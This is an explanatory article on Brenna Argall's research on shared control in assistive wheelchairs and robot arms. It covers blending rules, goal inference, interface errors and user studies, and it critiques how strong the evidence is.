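# Brenna Argall's research on shared autonomy in assistive robots

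## Why Argall wants machines to help without taking over

Assistive robots use sensors and software to do part of a physical task for a person with a disability. The most common examples in research are "smart" powered wheelchairs and robotic arms mounted on wheelchairs. In many of them, the person's commands and the robot's software together determine how the robot moves. Engineers call this shared autonomy, or shared control, and much of the research on it concerns which decisions the person and the robot should each make, and when.

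Brenna Argall has worked on that question since the early 2010s. She directs the assistive and rehabilitation robotics laboratory (argallab) at the Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago formerly called the Rehabilitation Institute of Chicago. According to the argallab staff page, she is also a professor of computer science, mechanical engineering, and physical medicine and rehabilitation at Northwestern University. According to her Northwestern profile, *Brenna Argall*, she took a mathematics degree at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, worked in computational biology at the National Institutes of Health, and returned to Carnegie Mellon for a doctorate in robotics, which she finished in 2009. She then did two years of postdoctoral work at EPFL in Lausanne.

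Argall's early research was on learning from demonstration, in which a person shows a robot how to do a task instead of programming it. She published a survey of the field with Chernova, Veloso and Browning in 2009. She carried this interest into her work on disability. In 2016 she won a CAREER award, a US National Science Foundation grant for early-career faculty, to study robots that learn from teachers with motor impairments. The schedule for HRI 2026, a conference on human-robot interaction, included a paper by her group on demonstrations given through limited interfaces.

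### Hard machines and poor interfaces

In *Turning Assistive Machines into Assistive Robots*, Argall (2015) starts from what she calls a paradox: people with more severe motor impairments often find it harder to operate the machines that might help them. The difficulty comes from the control interface, the device they use to give commands.

The familiar interface on a powered wheelchair is a two-axis joystick. It is proportional, meaning that a bigger push moves the chair faster. Many people with a high spinal cord injury, Parkinson's disease or ALS (a degenerative disease of the nerves that control movement) cannot use one. Some of them drive with a head array, a headrest with sensors that respond to the position of the head. Others use a sip-and-puff device, a straw that the user blows into or sucks on. The versions of these devices that Argall describes are not proportional. Each signal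 produces a preset speed, so blowing harder does not move the chair faster. Such interfaces also generally carry only one signal at a time, occasionally two.

A wheelchair user controls two things, heading and speed. The user of a robotic arm controls seven, with three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. Software converts the desired motion of the hand into joint motions, so the user need not think about each joint. A two-axis joystick can command only two of the seven at once, so the user has to switch between control modes, each of which connects the joystick to a different subset of the arm's movements. The smallest possible number of modes is the number of movements divided by the number of signals the interface can send at once, rounded up.

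| Interface | Signals at one time | Modes for a wheelchair | Modes for an arm with gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-axis joystick | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Two-axis joystick | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Head array or sip-and-puff with one signal | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Someone reaching for a cup with a joystick might slide the robotic hand across the table in one mode, switch modes to lower it, switch again to tilt it, and switch a third time to close the gripper. If the hand is a little too far left, they have to go back to the first mode. With a sip-and-puff straw, the same reach can take seven modes, each at a fixed speed. Even a wheelchair is awkward to drive with the straw, because it can't roll forward and turn at the same time. People who cannot move their own arms perhaps have the most to gain from a robotic one, but they are also likely to have the most limited controls.

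More than half of powered wheelchair users complain about control, according to a survey of 200 clinicians by Fehr, Langbein and Skaar (2000) that Argall cites. The figure is a rough guide because it comes from clinicians' reports about their patients. She also cites an estimate by Simpson, LoPresti and Cooper (2008) that between 1.4 and 2.1 million people would benefit from a smart wheelchair at least some of the time.

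Argall says that new ways of sensing a user's signals would make an enormous difference, but most of her laboratory's work up to 2015 kept to the commercial interfaces that people already used. Users know these interfaces, can physically operate them, and are not distracted from the task by them. The software therefore has to make up for what the interface cannot convey.

### Between teleoperation and full autonomy

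Argall describes a range of control that runs from teleoperation, in which the user alone controls the machine, to full autonomy, in which the robot carries out the whole task by itself. The software could in principle do everything, but Argall (2013) argues for an approach between the two in *Machine Learning for Shared Control with Assistive Machines*, a workshop paper that set out the programme of her new laboratory.

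Roboticists usually look for the division of control at which person and machine together perform better than either would alone. Argall thinks that in assistive machines, this division should ultimately depend on whether the user accepts the system, ahead of any performance score. She adds that an assistive system may stop short of full autonomy because its users want it to, not because the technology lacks robustness. She hypothesizes that the best division will differ with each user's abilities and preferences, and possibly with the task, which is why so much of her later work involves customization.

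On the laboratory's own wheelchair, the most basic form of sharing is collision avoidance. The software predicts where the user's command will lead. If the path meets an obstacle, the machine gradually takes over, only as much as safety requires, and returns control to the user as soon as possible. Many smart wheelchairs from other groups steer and avoid obstacles themselves but leave the destination and route to the user. Some also plan the route, which Argall considers especially suitable for people with cognitive impairments. With robotic arms, the user typically chooses at least the task or the object.

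Her 2018 review, *Autonomy in Rehabilitation Robotics*, again argues that autonomy could make rehabilitation machines less work to operate and perhaps let more people use them, with greater potential benefit for people with more severe impairments. These machines still seldom had this kind of autonomy, and she warns that bringing it into clinical use raises serious and often subtle considerations. *CoNav Chair*, a University of Michigan paper on a smart wheelchair, similarly argues for an approach between full autonomy and manual control. It says that research on robotic wheelchairs has tended towards either full autonomy or improved manual control, and that both can reduce efficiency and trust.

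Argall has several reasons for leaving so much control with the user, and they are not equally well supported. She puts user preference first. In both the 2013 and the 2015 paper, she writes that people who depend on these machines "overwhelmingly" want to hand over as little control as possible, and she cites the same two works each time. One is a review by Biddiss and Chau (2007) of 25 years of research on why people use or abandon artificial arms. Argall draws on it for the finding that reported rejection rates run from 6% to 100%, with unsatisfactory control as a major reason. This is good evidence that people give up devices they cannot control well, but weak evidence about autonomy, since a person who abandons a clumsy artificial arm has not turned down one that could do more on its own.

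The other citation, Lankenau and Röfer's *A versatile and safe mobility assistant* (2001), is an engineering article about the Bremen autonomous wheelchair. Its abstract covers detecting and avoiding obstacles and mentions no survey of users. *The Bremen Autonomous Wheelchair*, a slide presentation by Röfer, Lankenau and colleagues on the same project, covers the architecture, sonar, obstacle avoidance and navigation. So "overwhelmingly" looks too strong for the sources behind it. In 2013 the claim was closer to a working assumption than to a finding, though it may well be true, and some participants in Argall's later experiments did give up performance to keep control.

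Her second reason is that a wheelchair carries its user and a prosthesis is attached to the body, so when the machine makes a wrong move, the person does too. Argall infers that such users can be very particular about what innovations they will tolerate. She contrasts them with people in search-and-rescue or manufacturing teams, who usually have to adapt to a robot's limitations. Assistive users may be much less willing to do so, and many would have to unlearn a way of coping they already have.

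In the abstract of her September 2016 talk for the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *RI Seminar*, Argall called the right allocation of control "absolutely essential" and critical to whether society adopts physically assistive robots. In 2013 she knew of four commercial smart wheelchair ventures, of which two had ended and one sold its product only to researchers. Cost, reliability and insurance could also explain this poor record, so it is not enough on its own to establish that badly divided control was to blame.

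### What it means to be in charge

Argall's laboratory was founded on the principle that machines should make people more able while leaving them "still ultimately in control". This is difficult because a user's commands can be dangerous or unintended. Carlson and Demiris (2012), in *Collaborative Control for a Robotic Wheelchair*, note that powered wheelchair users often struggle to drive safely, and that some can get around only with an assistant beside them. A wheelchair that obeyed every command from such a driver could injure them.

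The University of Bremen group's 1998 slides on the wheelchair Rolland list two safety requirements: the chair must not collide with anything, and it must execute the user's commands. It cannot do both when the user steers at a wall. The group later chose to modify the user's commands when necessary. In *Controlling an Automated Wheelchair via Joystick/Head-Joystick Supported by Smart Driving Assistance* (Röfer, Mandel and Laue, 2009), eight untrained people drove a course with a hand joystick and with a proportional head joystick. The software changed the chair's speed and turning whenever an obstacle blocked the commanded path, and it prevented all collisions. The sample was small, but the result makes it hard to defend a chair that always obeys its user.

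Argall does not oppose all machine intervention, since her own wheelchair takes over before a crash. Intervention is harder to get right when the machine cannot tell whether a command is a mistake or intentional. A driver who wants to pull up close to a table may send exactly the same signal as one who is about to hit it. This is why her group puts so much effort into intent inference, which means estimating a user's goal from the commands given so far.

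If authority does not mean that the machine obeys every command, it could still mean that the user chooses the goal, controls most of each movement, or can switch the assistance off. A machine can allow any one of these without the others. With the Bremen wheelchair that Mandel (2026) presents in *Smart Wheelchair With Semi And Fully Autonomous Navigation*, a person can name a destination aloud and let the chair drive there, which leaves them in control of the goal but almost none of the movement. They can also steer with a joystick while the software assists, which gives them control of most of the movement. Neither arrangement determines whether they can turn the software off. The wheelchair that Argall's group tested in 2026 has separate override buttons for that.

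In a test run from Argall's 2015 paper, a driver approached two doors. When her steering began to favour one of them, the software adopted that door as the goal. She kept control until she stopped issuing commands, and then the autonomy took over completely. She had chosen the destination, but by doing nothing she had also handed over all the driving. This is a relief for someone who finds every command tiring, but it would surprise someone who had only paused to think.

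A single scale from teleoperation to autonomy cannot represent such differences. The mini review *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (2018) recounts Miller's 2017 objection that "levels of autonomy" reduce a many-sided relationship to one dimension, and Endsley's 2018 reply defending their benefits. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) lists operational, intentional and shared autonomy as separate kinds even while a robot is running. This matters for Argall's claim about preference, because people who dislike ceding "control" may dislike losing the choice of where to go and care much less about who makes the small corrections on the way. An experiment that varies only the machine's share of the steering cannot distinguish between these two losses.

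Scholars of disability raise a different worry, which is about who decides what counts as help. Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024), in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, use "ableist paternalism" for well-meant interference whose only justification is that the person has a disability. They speak of "robot-mediated paternalism" when a robot takes part in an action meant to benefit a user who does not know its aim or does not want it. The word "mediated" keeps the responsibility with the people who designed the robot. Wheelchairs are among their examples, because a robotic wheelchair has a high capacity to override what its user wants. (The three returned to the subject at the 2026 HRI conference with a paper on disability justice.)

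They write that good care sometimes requires overriding a person, as when a caregiver steps in to keep someone with dementia safe. In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang and colleagues (2026) warn that pursuing complete independence can strip users of control, while embracing interdependence uncritically risks paternalism.

Argall's approach does fairly well on this test. A collision guard that the user understands and has agreed to is not paternalistic under Ghosh and colleagues' definition. Her 2013 requirement that users be able to anticipate transfers of control also helps, since it keeps them aware of what the machine is doing. But Ghosh and colleagues warn that designers who see disability as a deficit that technology should fix are more likely to build paternalistic robots, and Argall does describe autonomy as filling a gap left by an impairment.

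One of her proposals is more open to objection. With Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi, a colleague at the Chicago hospital, she planned to vary how the user and the machine split control to encourage users to relearn lost movement, such as by giving them more of the work as their skill grew. Argall calls the recovery of function the gold standard of rehabilitation, and many patients would surely agree. But someone who is trying to get to lunch may not want a training session, so a machine that holds back help for the user's own good is acceptable only if the user knows about it and wants it.

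## How the algorithms divide control

When a person and a robot both command the same arm, some rule has to turn the two commands into one motion. Engineers call this rule arbitration. A common version is linear blending, which takes a weighted average:

u = (1 − a) u_user + a u_robot

Here u_user is the velocity the person commands, u_robot is the velocity the software would choose to reach the goal it has inferred, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. At a = 0 the person is teleoperating, and at a = 1 the robot moves by itself. The weight usually rises with the software's confidence about the goal, up to a ceiling below 1, so the person's command always affects the motion.

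Suppose a stays at 0 until confidence reaches 0.3, then rises in a straight line to 0.6 at confidence 0.8, and goes no higher. Confidence of 0.55 is halfway up the slope, so a = 0.3. If the user commands 10 cm/s to the right and the robot commands 10 cm/s forward, the arm moves 7 cm/s to the right and 3 cm/s forward. This turns the user's commanded direction about 23 degrees towards the inferred goal.

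The starting point, the slope and the ceiling determine how much control the user keeps, but the formula doesn't specify their values. Argall's group has mostly set them by trial and, in some experiments, let users tune the weight themselves. In Gopinath and Argall (2020), *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, the ceiling is 0.7 and the other two settings depend on the number of possible goals. With five objects on a table, the robot starts helping when the most likely object reaches a probability of 24%, and its help reaches the ceiling at 28%. The robot can therefore supply 70% of the blend while heading for an object that, by its own estimate, the user probably doesn't want. The average weight in the study was much lower, at about 0.25.

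### Inferring the goal

The weight is only as good as the guess about the goal. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, make that guess with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The software starts with a prior, which is a probability for each object the user might be reaching for. In their tests all objects began equal. After each command it computes

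new belief in goal g ∝ P(command | g) × Σ P(g | g′) × old belief in g′

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The sum, which runs over every goal g′ that the user might have had a moment ago, allows for a change of mind. Jain and Argall put the chance of one at 10% per step. The other factor is the likelihood, meaning how probable the command would be if g were the goal. They assume that people tend to give commands that agree with what the autonomy itself would do to reach g, and a number called the rationality index sets how strong that tendency is. A low index allows for clumsy interfaces, impairments and distraction. They also multiply in a likelihood based on how close the hand is to each object.

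Confidence is the difference in probability between the two most probable goals. The invented example below has two objects, a cup and a bowl. The first two commands are each twice as likely if the user wants the cup, and the third is twice as likely if they want the bowl. The last column shows the result of the blending rule from the earlier example.

| | Cup | Bowl | Confidence | Weight a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
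| Before any command | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| After a command towards the cup | 67% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| After another towards the cup | 78% | 22% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| After one towards the bowl | 56% | 44% | 0.13 | 0 |

A single contrary command is enough to switch off the help here. This is useful because Jain and Argall think help towards the wrong goal is often worse than none.

They tested the method with 12 able-bodied novices and a robotic arm. First the participants watched 30 recorded movements of the arm and tried to name the object it was heading for. The algorithm was right more often, but the participants were more willing to say they were unsure. The participants then drove the arm themselves with a three-axis joystick, sometimes changing goals on the way. An older method that scores the whole path so far identified the goal sooner, but after a participant changed goals, it often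 gave high confidence to the wrong one. The Bayesian method that used both commands and distance did significantly better after these changes.

Participants also completed tasks faster with assistance. This is weaker evidence, because practice could explain some of the improvement. They did all the unassisted trials first, then the trials with a distance-only version, and then those with the full version.

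The same kind of update still appears in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), which combines the operator's commands with their gaze. Argall's group has generally not used extra sensors such as gaze trackers.

Assistive users often stop giving commands because they are tired or need to switch modes, and the software then has no new evidence. In the wheelchair run with the two doors, the autonomy took over when the driver stopped giving commands. With the inference method that Gopinath and Argall propose, the assistance fades out instead, because without commands the probabilities drift back towards equality and fall below the threshold for help.

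In 500 simulated trials, excluding silent periods, their method identified the goal 87.46% of the time and the recursive Bayesian update 87.43%. The case for the new method therefore rests on how it treats silence rather than on accuracy. The simulated person moved more or less straight toward the goal, which is the pattern the method uses to infer the goal. The simulation shows that the inference works if people move that way, but it can't show that someone with a tremor who uses a head array moves that way.

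### Choosing a mode that gives the goal away

Some commands give the software little information about the user's goal. If a cup and a bowl stand side by side at the same distance, pushing the arm forward fits both equally well, while pushing it left shows that the user wants the object on the left. With a limited interface, the user can make only the movements that the current control mode allows. Gopinath and Argall's main idea is to have the software pick the mode in which the user's next command will give the most information about the goal.

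The algorithm takes each direction of movement in turn and simulates a push along it, both ways, to see what the goal probabilities would become. It scores the result on four features:

- the probability of the likeliest goal
- its lead over the runner-up
- the total spread among all the goals
- how quickly the probabilities would diverge if the movement went on

For each direction, it multiplies the first three and averages the product with the fourth. It then adds up the scores of all the directions in each mode and selects the mode with the highest total.

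This helps the robot directly and the user only indirectly. Someone who wants to go forward may end up in the left-right mode, and the assumption is that better-aimed help will make up for the detour. Users kept a good deal of authority in the pilot study, since the software changed modes only when they requested it by pressing a button, and they could change back. Some did so immediately, without giving any commands in the suggested mode.

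With a head array, the study's eight participants needed significantly fewer button presses when they could request a mode. With a joystick, they switched modes manually less often, but the requests offset the reduction. Completion times did not differ significantly. Participants preferred having the feature, although they succeeded in 148 of 160 trials with it and 94 of 96 without it. Nearly all the failures came in a harder task that involved pouring.

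Gopinath and Argall think the presses fell because the robot could help more, but the robot's average weight rose only from 0.25 to 0.27, which was not significant. The presses may instead have fallen because a request jumps straight to one of the seven modes, which a head-array user otherwise has to cycle through one at a time.

### What the user meant and what the interface registered

All of these methods assume that the user meant the command they gave. That is risky with a sip-and-puff straw, on which a soft puff might move the arm and a hard puff might switch modes. Someone who puffs a little too hard switches modes by accident, and the software then treats the switch as evidence about their goal.

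Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2021), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, model the steps in between. The user decides on an action, such as moving forward. They then choose the physical input that they believe will produce it, and they may misremember which one that is. Finally the interface registers an input, which may differ from the one they meant. The software observes only the last step and reasons backwards:

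P(action | registered input) ∝ P(action) × Σ P(registered input | meant input) × P(meant input | action)

The sum covers every input the user might have meant. The researchers measured its two probabilities for each person. For one, they showed participants an action and asked which input would produce it. For the other, they asked participants for a particular input, such as a soft puff, and recorded what the sensor picked up.

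Suppose a soft puff means "move forward" and a hard puff means "switch modes." A user knows these controls perfectly, but 20% of their soft puffs register as hard, while 90% of their hard puffs register correctly. If the task makes it 95% likely that the user wanted to move forward and 5% likely that they wanted to switch modes, a puff that registers as hard has about an 81% chance of being an accident. If the two actions were equally likely beforehand, that chance drops to 18%. Because the result depends heavily on P(action), the software needs a good model of what the user would want to do at each point in the task.

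When the inferred input differs from the registered one and the confidence level is high enough, the software can either block the input or replace it with the inferred one. Otherwise, it passes the input through unchanged. In simulation, replacing worked best and blocking came second. Both lost much of their advantage when the simulated user had a poor grasp of the controls, which suggests that training matters as much as the algorithm. But the simulated errors came from the same model that the software used to undo them, so the simulation tests the inference method more than the model. In a study where ten people steered a simulated point with a sip-and-puff device, assistance reduced completion time, mode switches, workload and frustration.

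A robot arm in a real kitchen isn't given a model of what its user wants. *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall, 2024) describes software that works without one and intervenes only to prevent collisions. The software predicts where each command would move the robot's hand and lets the command through unless the hand would hit a known object. If it would, the software assumes the user didn't intend that action and estimates what they meant from their earlier commands and the time since the last one. It then corrects the command, or blocks it if the estimate is too uncertain.

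Two people with spinal cord injuries tried this with a sip-and-puff interface, fetching a cup from a shelf. Without help, they had 2 and 11 collisions over two trials each, and with help they had none. The second participant also finished about 30% sooner with help, though he completed only one of his two trials both with and without it. Mode switches increased with help, and both participants found the robot obstructive. This isn't surprising, since the software treats all contact as unintended and would overrule a person trying to nudge a plate aside.

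### Reconstructing limited demonstrations

An interface also distorts what a robot learns from its user. If someone uses a sip-and-puff to teach an arm to reach for a cup, the recording contains only one movement at a time. A robot that copies it will move in the same halting way, even though the arm can make those movements simultaneously.

*Interface-Aware Trajectory Reconstruction of Limited Demonstrations for Robot Learning* (Barsoum, Nejati Javaremi and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that aims to recover the movement the person would have made without the restriction. It uses fixed rules instead of the probability model. The algorithm cuts the recording wherever the user changed modes and discards very short pieces, which are usually by-products of cycling through the modes. It leaves a piece unchanged if the hand came close to an obstacle or the gripper was opening or closing.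 It merges the remaining neighbouring pieces by stretching the shorter one to the duration of the longer one and combining them so that both movements happen at once, and repeats this until no more pieces can be merged. For example, a 10 cm slide to the left lasting four seconds, followed by a 10 cm descent lasting two, becomes a 14 cm diagonal lasting four.

Whether the algorithm treats a sequence of movements as deliberate depends on the interface. If a joystick user moves along one axis and then the other, the algorithm keeps the order, because the user could have done both at once. It merges the same movements from a sip-and-puff user, who had to make them one at a time. Barsoum and colleagues acknowledge that this is a mistake when the sip-and-puff user wanted that order. For example, someone carrying a full glass has good reason to finish moving before tilting it, and a rule about obstacles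 and grippers might not account for that.

Across six tasks, including stirring, cutting tofu and brushing hair, reconstruction shortened joystick demonstrations by 26% in time and 12% in distance, and sip-and-puff demonstrations by 33% and 24%. The time saving is nearly automatic, since movements once made in sequence now overlap. Showing that a robot can learn from the reconstructed demonstrations is harder. On the first arm, some of the learned movements ran into joint limits, and fitting a peg into a hole failed for lack of precision. All three tasks tested on a second arm, which had freely turning joints, succeeded.

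One of the researchers gave all the demonstrations. The paper's abstract describes the new trajectories as respecting user preferences, but no users with motor impairments have yet been asked whether they do. Li and colleagues (2026), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, address the same problem by using demonstrations to measure progress on a task and letting the robot look for shorter routes. Their method needs fewer rules about the interface but requires the robot to explore.

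### When the average is worse than either command

Linear blending has a well-known flaw: it can combine two safe commands into an unsafe one. For example, as a wheelchair approaches a post, the driver might steer left to go round it while the software has planned a route to the right. Either route would be safe, but with equal weights the two swerves cancel out and the chair drives into the post.

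Averaging the driver's and the software's commands can steer the chair into a post even when both are heading for the same destination. The safe commands fall into two groups with unsafe commands between them, and the average can be one of the unsafe ones. A better guess about the goal won't fix this. A collision check after the averaging would prevent the crash, but it might leave the chair stopped in front of the post with the driver and the software still steering in different directions.

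In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) proposes probabilistic blending, which combines probabilities for whole routes instead of averaging two commands. Say the driver's commands make left 80% likely and right 20%, while the software's plan gives left 40% and right 60%. Multiplying gives 0.32 for left and 0.12 for right, so the chair goes left. The route through the post scores close to zero, so the chair doesn't take it. If each side's probabilities form a single bell curve, the product peaks at a weighted average of the two centres, so linear blending is a special case of this method.

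Trautman proves that linear blending is suboptimal in agreeability, safety and efficiency, using mathematical definitions of all three. For a real driver to benefit, the software also needs realistic probabilities for the routes they might take, and a sip-and-puff device provides little information for estimating them.

In *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) use software that tests about 10,000 possible inputs many times a second, spread evenly over everything the user could command. It predicts where each input would take the machine over a short horizon, discards those that lead somewhere unsafe, and sends the machine the remaining input closest to the user's own. The software has no goal or preferred route, so a driver already steering safely to the left of the post continues to the left.

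They also derive a limit on how far the software can alter a safe command. The limit is the volume of the input space divided by twice the number of samples. This works for a machine with one input, where 10,000 samples give a limit of 0.0001 on a scale from −1 to 1. For their simulated car, which has three inputs, the paper reports 0.0002, but that can't be right because a volume divided by a count is a distance only in one dimension. Ten thousand samples spread over three inputs leave only about 20 values for each, so the sample nearest to the user's command is typically a few hundredths away. That is still a small change, and the software could avoid it by checking the user's exact command first and passing it on if it is safe.

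Twenty people tried the system on a simulated balancing robot and the simulated car. Their only task was to stay safe. With assistance, they stayed safe significantly more often and for longer, and they strongly preferred having it. Some deliberately drove at the edge of danger to see whether the system would keep them safe.

The method requires a definition of unsafe states and a model of how the machine will respond. Broad and colleagues learned this model from data and added a hand-tuned safety margin to cover errors. The method also assumes that the user will hold nearly the same input until the end of the horizon. The software may therefore step in too early when a driver means to approach a table quickly and brake late.

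Of these schemes, a purely protective system best fits Argall's wish to leave users in charge, but it also reduces their work the least. Someone using a sip-and-puff device must still command every movement and mode switch themselves, whereas linear blending can move the robot's hand towards the cup.

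## Experiments that compare and customize assistance

None of these control schemes determines how much help a particular person should get. If user acceptance is the deciding factor, as Argall wrote in 2013, one obvious approach is to let users set the amount of help themselves.

### Letting users tune the robot

In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (2016), Gopinath, Jain and Argall had 17 people tune the linear blending of a robotic arm. Thirteen were uninjured (average age 26), and four were men with spinal cord injuries in the neck (average age 35).

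An engineer would normally tune such a system by defining a cost and having a computer find the settings that minimize it. The general form is

J = h(final state) + ∫ k(state, command) dt

The first term might be how far the robot's hand ends up from the cup. The second adds up something like time or energy along the way. Gopinath and colleagues deliberately left J undefined. They thought a person's real cost function probably includes comfort, independence and satisfaction, and that nobody was likely to find its exact form. Earlier systems that minimized a simpler cost function had improved performance but sometimes left users less satisfied. Users of one such system (You and Hauser, 2012) tolerated a loss of control only for a significant gain in performance.

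Gopinath's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics*, compares the problem to air conditioning in a car. A fully automatic system would have to work out what the passengers are wearing and what mood they are in, whereas a passenger can just ask for slightly cooler air. Asking also works when someone's needs change, for example because a disease progresses or rehabilitation succeeds.

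Participants controlled a robot arm with a joystick. They practised by reaching for a coffee carafe, then did two tasks in an order that varied between people. In one, they reached for a mug from the side or a box from above. In the other, they put a spoon attached to the arm into one of two bowls. Before tuning the assistance, they tried teleoperation and preset minimum, medium and maximum levels of assistance.

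Tuning started from the medium level. Participants made requests such as "more" or "little less," and an operator adjusted the blending rule's three settings accordingly: the confidence at which help starts, the confidence at which it peaks, and the maximum amount of help. Each setting initially moved by 0.1, or by 0.05 for a "little" change. If someone asked for more help and then immediately for less, the operator halved the step to keep the settings from swinging back and forth.

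In the earlier example, help starts at confidence 0.3 and peaks at 0.8 with a ceiling of 0.6, so the robot's weight is 0.30 at confidence 0.55. If the user says "more," the three settings move to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7, which raises the weight to 0.49. If the user then says "less," the halved step lowers it to 0.43.

The published rule for "less" also lowers the confidence at which help starts. With the original settings, it reduces the weight from 0.30 to 0.25 at confidence 0.55, but raises it from 0.12 to 0.14 at confidence 0.4. Saying "less" because the robot was stepping in too early would therefore have made that problem slightly worse.

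All 17 participants settled on a setting within 15 minutes, taking 10 minutes on average. Gopinath and colleagues say this suggests that optimal settings exist, but it shows only that people stopped asking for changes. Many of them changed their settings again for the second task.

### What people gave up to keep control

Each participant tuned the arm twice, for 34 rounds in all. In seven rounds, the chosen setting was slower than the maximum level by at least one standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in an average. In 14 rounds, it required more mode switches. Participants had already tried the maximum level, so Gopinath and colleagues conclude they were not simply minimizing time or effort.

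The seven slow rounds are weak evidence for this. With only three trials per setting, a gap that large would appear by chance in roughly one round in five, or about seven of the 34 rounds, even if the two settings were equally fast.

The changes between the first and second tasks are more convincing. The uninjured participants reduced the assistance for the second task (p = 0.006) and performed worse at the setting they chose. Performance at the preset levels did not differ significantly between the two tasks, so the decline was probably not just because the second task was harder. These participants appear to have accepted worse performance to do more themselves.

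The participants with spinal cord injuries instead increased the assistance (p = 0.020), finished the second task faster and switched modes less often. They may still have wanted a good deal of control, since every chosen setting was between the minimum and maximum presets, inclusive. But the clearest evidence in this experiment of people giving up performance to keep control comes from the participants without injuries.

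Later papers have overstated these results. Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, cite the experiment as showing that wheelchair users with spinal cord injuries prefer to keep as much control as possible. *SARI* (2022), a paper on robots that learn from repeated interaction, cites it as part of the evidence that disabled adults prefer shared autonomy to both full autonomy and purely manual control. But the experiment had only four participants with injuries, who asked for more help as they went on, and it had no condition in which the robot worked alone.

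Customization may also have narrowed the gap between the two groups. The injured participants were significantly slower than the other group under teleoperation and at the minimum and maximum levels, but not at their chosen settings (p = 0.096). Gopinath and colleagues call the groups "statistically equivalent" in that condition, but this claim is too strong, because with four people in one group a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. Practice may also have contributed, since everyone had just spent several minutes using settings close to the one they chose.

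In a questionnaire, participants rated the usefulness of the assistance at 5.9 out of 7, their own contribution at 5.5 and the robot's at 5.1. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that people were perhaps not ready to give up control altogether. But the contribution ratings measure how much people thought they had done, which may not be how much they wanted to do.

### Comparing control paradigms on a wheelchair

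The arm experiment used only a joystick. In *The Effect of Robotic Wheelchair Control Paradigm and Interface* (2017), Erdogan and Argall varied both the interface and the way control was shared, and assessed users' performance, effort and preferences. According to Northwestern University's *Robotic Wheelchair* page, the laboratory's wheelchair study included volunteers with high-level spinal cord injuries and compared several interfaces and control-sharing methods. The laboratory had also developed software for the chair to detect doorways, slopes, drop-offs and places to dock.

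Nejati Javaremi and Argall cite the 2017 paper for the claim that no single way of sharing control suits everyone, because people differ in how they want control divided. This claim supports customization more directly than it supports keeping the robot's share small, because if preferences differ, some people will want the robot to do more.

The same research led to a different way of customizing assistance. In *Prediction of user preference over shared-control paradigms for a robotic wheelchair*, Erdogan and Argall (2017) worked on using measurements that a computer can calculate to predict which arrangement a person would prefer. A good prediction could spare someone with a tiring interface from trying every option. It could also go out of date quickly, since participants in the arm experiment changed their preferred settings between two tasks in a single session. A prediction therefore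 seems safer as a starting point that the user can change.

### Measuring when someone needs help

Nejati Javaremi and Argall looked for signs that a task was becoming difficult, so that a robot could adjust its help without stopping to ask. Eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 uninjured people operated a robotic arm without assistance, using a joystick, a head array and a sip-and-puff device. Each person did two of six household tasks, such as pouring cereal, unscrewing a jar lid or putting a plate in a dish rack. They did each task twice with each interface they could use, then rated how easy the task, the robot and the interface were.

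The researchers compared these ratings with measurements from the same trials. For the frequency of commands, the software kept a running estimate:

new estimate = w × recent rate + (1 − w) × old estimate

The recent rate came from the last 10 commands, and w set how quickly the estimate responded to a change. The software measured smoothness by analysing the frequencies in the movement, because jerky motion contains more high frequencies.

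The table gives each measure's correlation with perceived difficulty. A value of 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship, and 0 means none.

| Measure | Spinal cord injury | Uninjured |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of commands | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Number of mode switches | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Smoothness of commands | −0.37 | −0.48 |
| Smoothness of the arm's path | −0.47 | −0.65 |
| Completion time | 0.29 | 0.55 |
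| Heart rate variability | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.10 (not significant) |

People found a task harder when they gave commands more often, switched modes more and moved the arm less smoothly. Nejati Javaremi and Argall propose that a robot could treat any of these changes as a cue to give more help or a different kind. Completion time is less useful for this because the robot can measure it only after the task ends.

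All five significant correlations were weaker in the injured group. Based on the squared correlations, the smoothness of the arm's path accounted for about 42% of the variation in how hard uninjured people found the task, but only 22% for people with spinal cord injuries. A robot that relied on path smoothness alone would often misjudge how hard an injured user found the task.

The correlations also combine trials from all three interfaces, which may exaggerate their usefulness. Suppose everyone finds the sip-and-puff device harder than the joystick and moves the arm less smoothly with it. Smoothness would then correlate with difficulty even if it didn't show when a particular sip-and-puff user was struggling. The interface in use is already known, so the robot needs signs that someone is having more trouble than usual with it.

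In this study, the person alone controlled the arm's path. When the robot shares control, its commands can make the path smoother even while the user is still struggling. Measuring the smoothness of the user's commands instead avoids some of this problem, but that measure correlated less strongly with difficulty.

Nejati Javaremi and Argall conclude that robots should learn mainly from people with the relevant impairments, though they think data from both groups may be acceptable for measures based only on the user's commands. The case for separate data is plausible, but the groups also differed in age and sex. The eight injured participants averaged 45 years old and included one woman, while the uninjured participants averaged 27 and half were women. The researchers say these differences are a problem for the heart measurements, and age could also have affected how people handled the arm.

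Even a perfect measure of difficulty would not show whether someone wanted help. In the earlier experiment, the uninjured people who tuned the arm chose less assistance even though it made their performance worse. A robot that automatically helped whenever they struggled would have overridden that choice.

### What other groups found about preference

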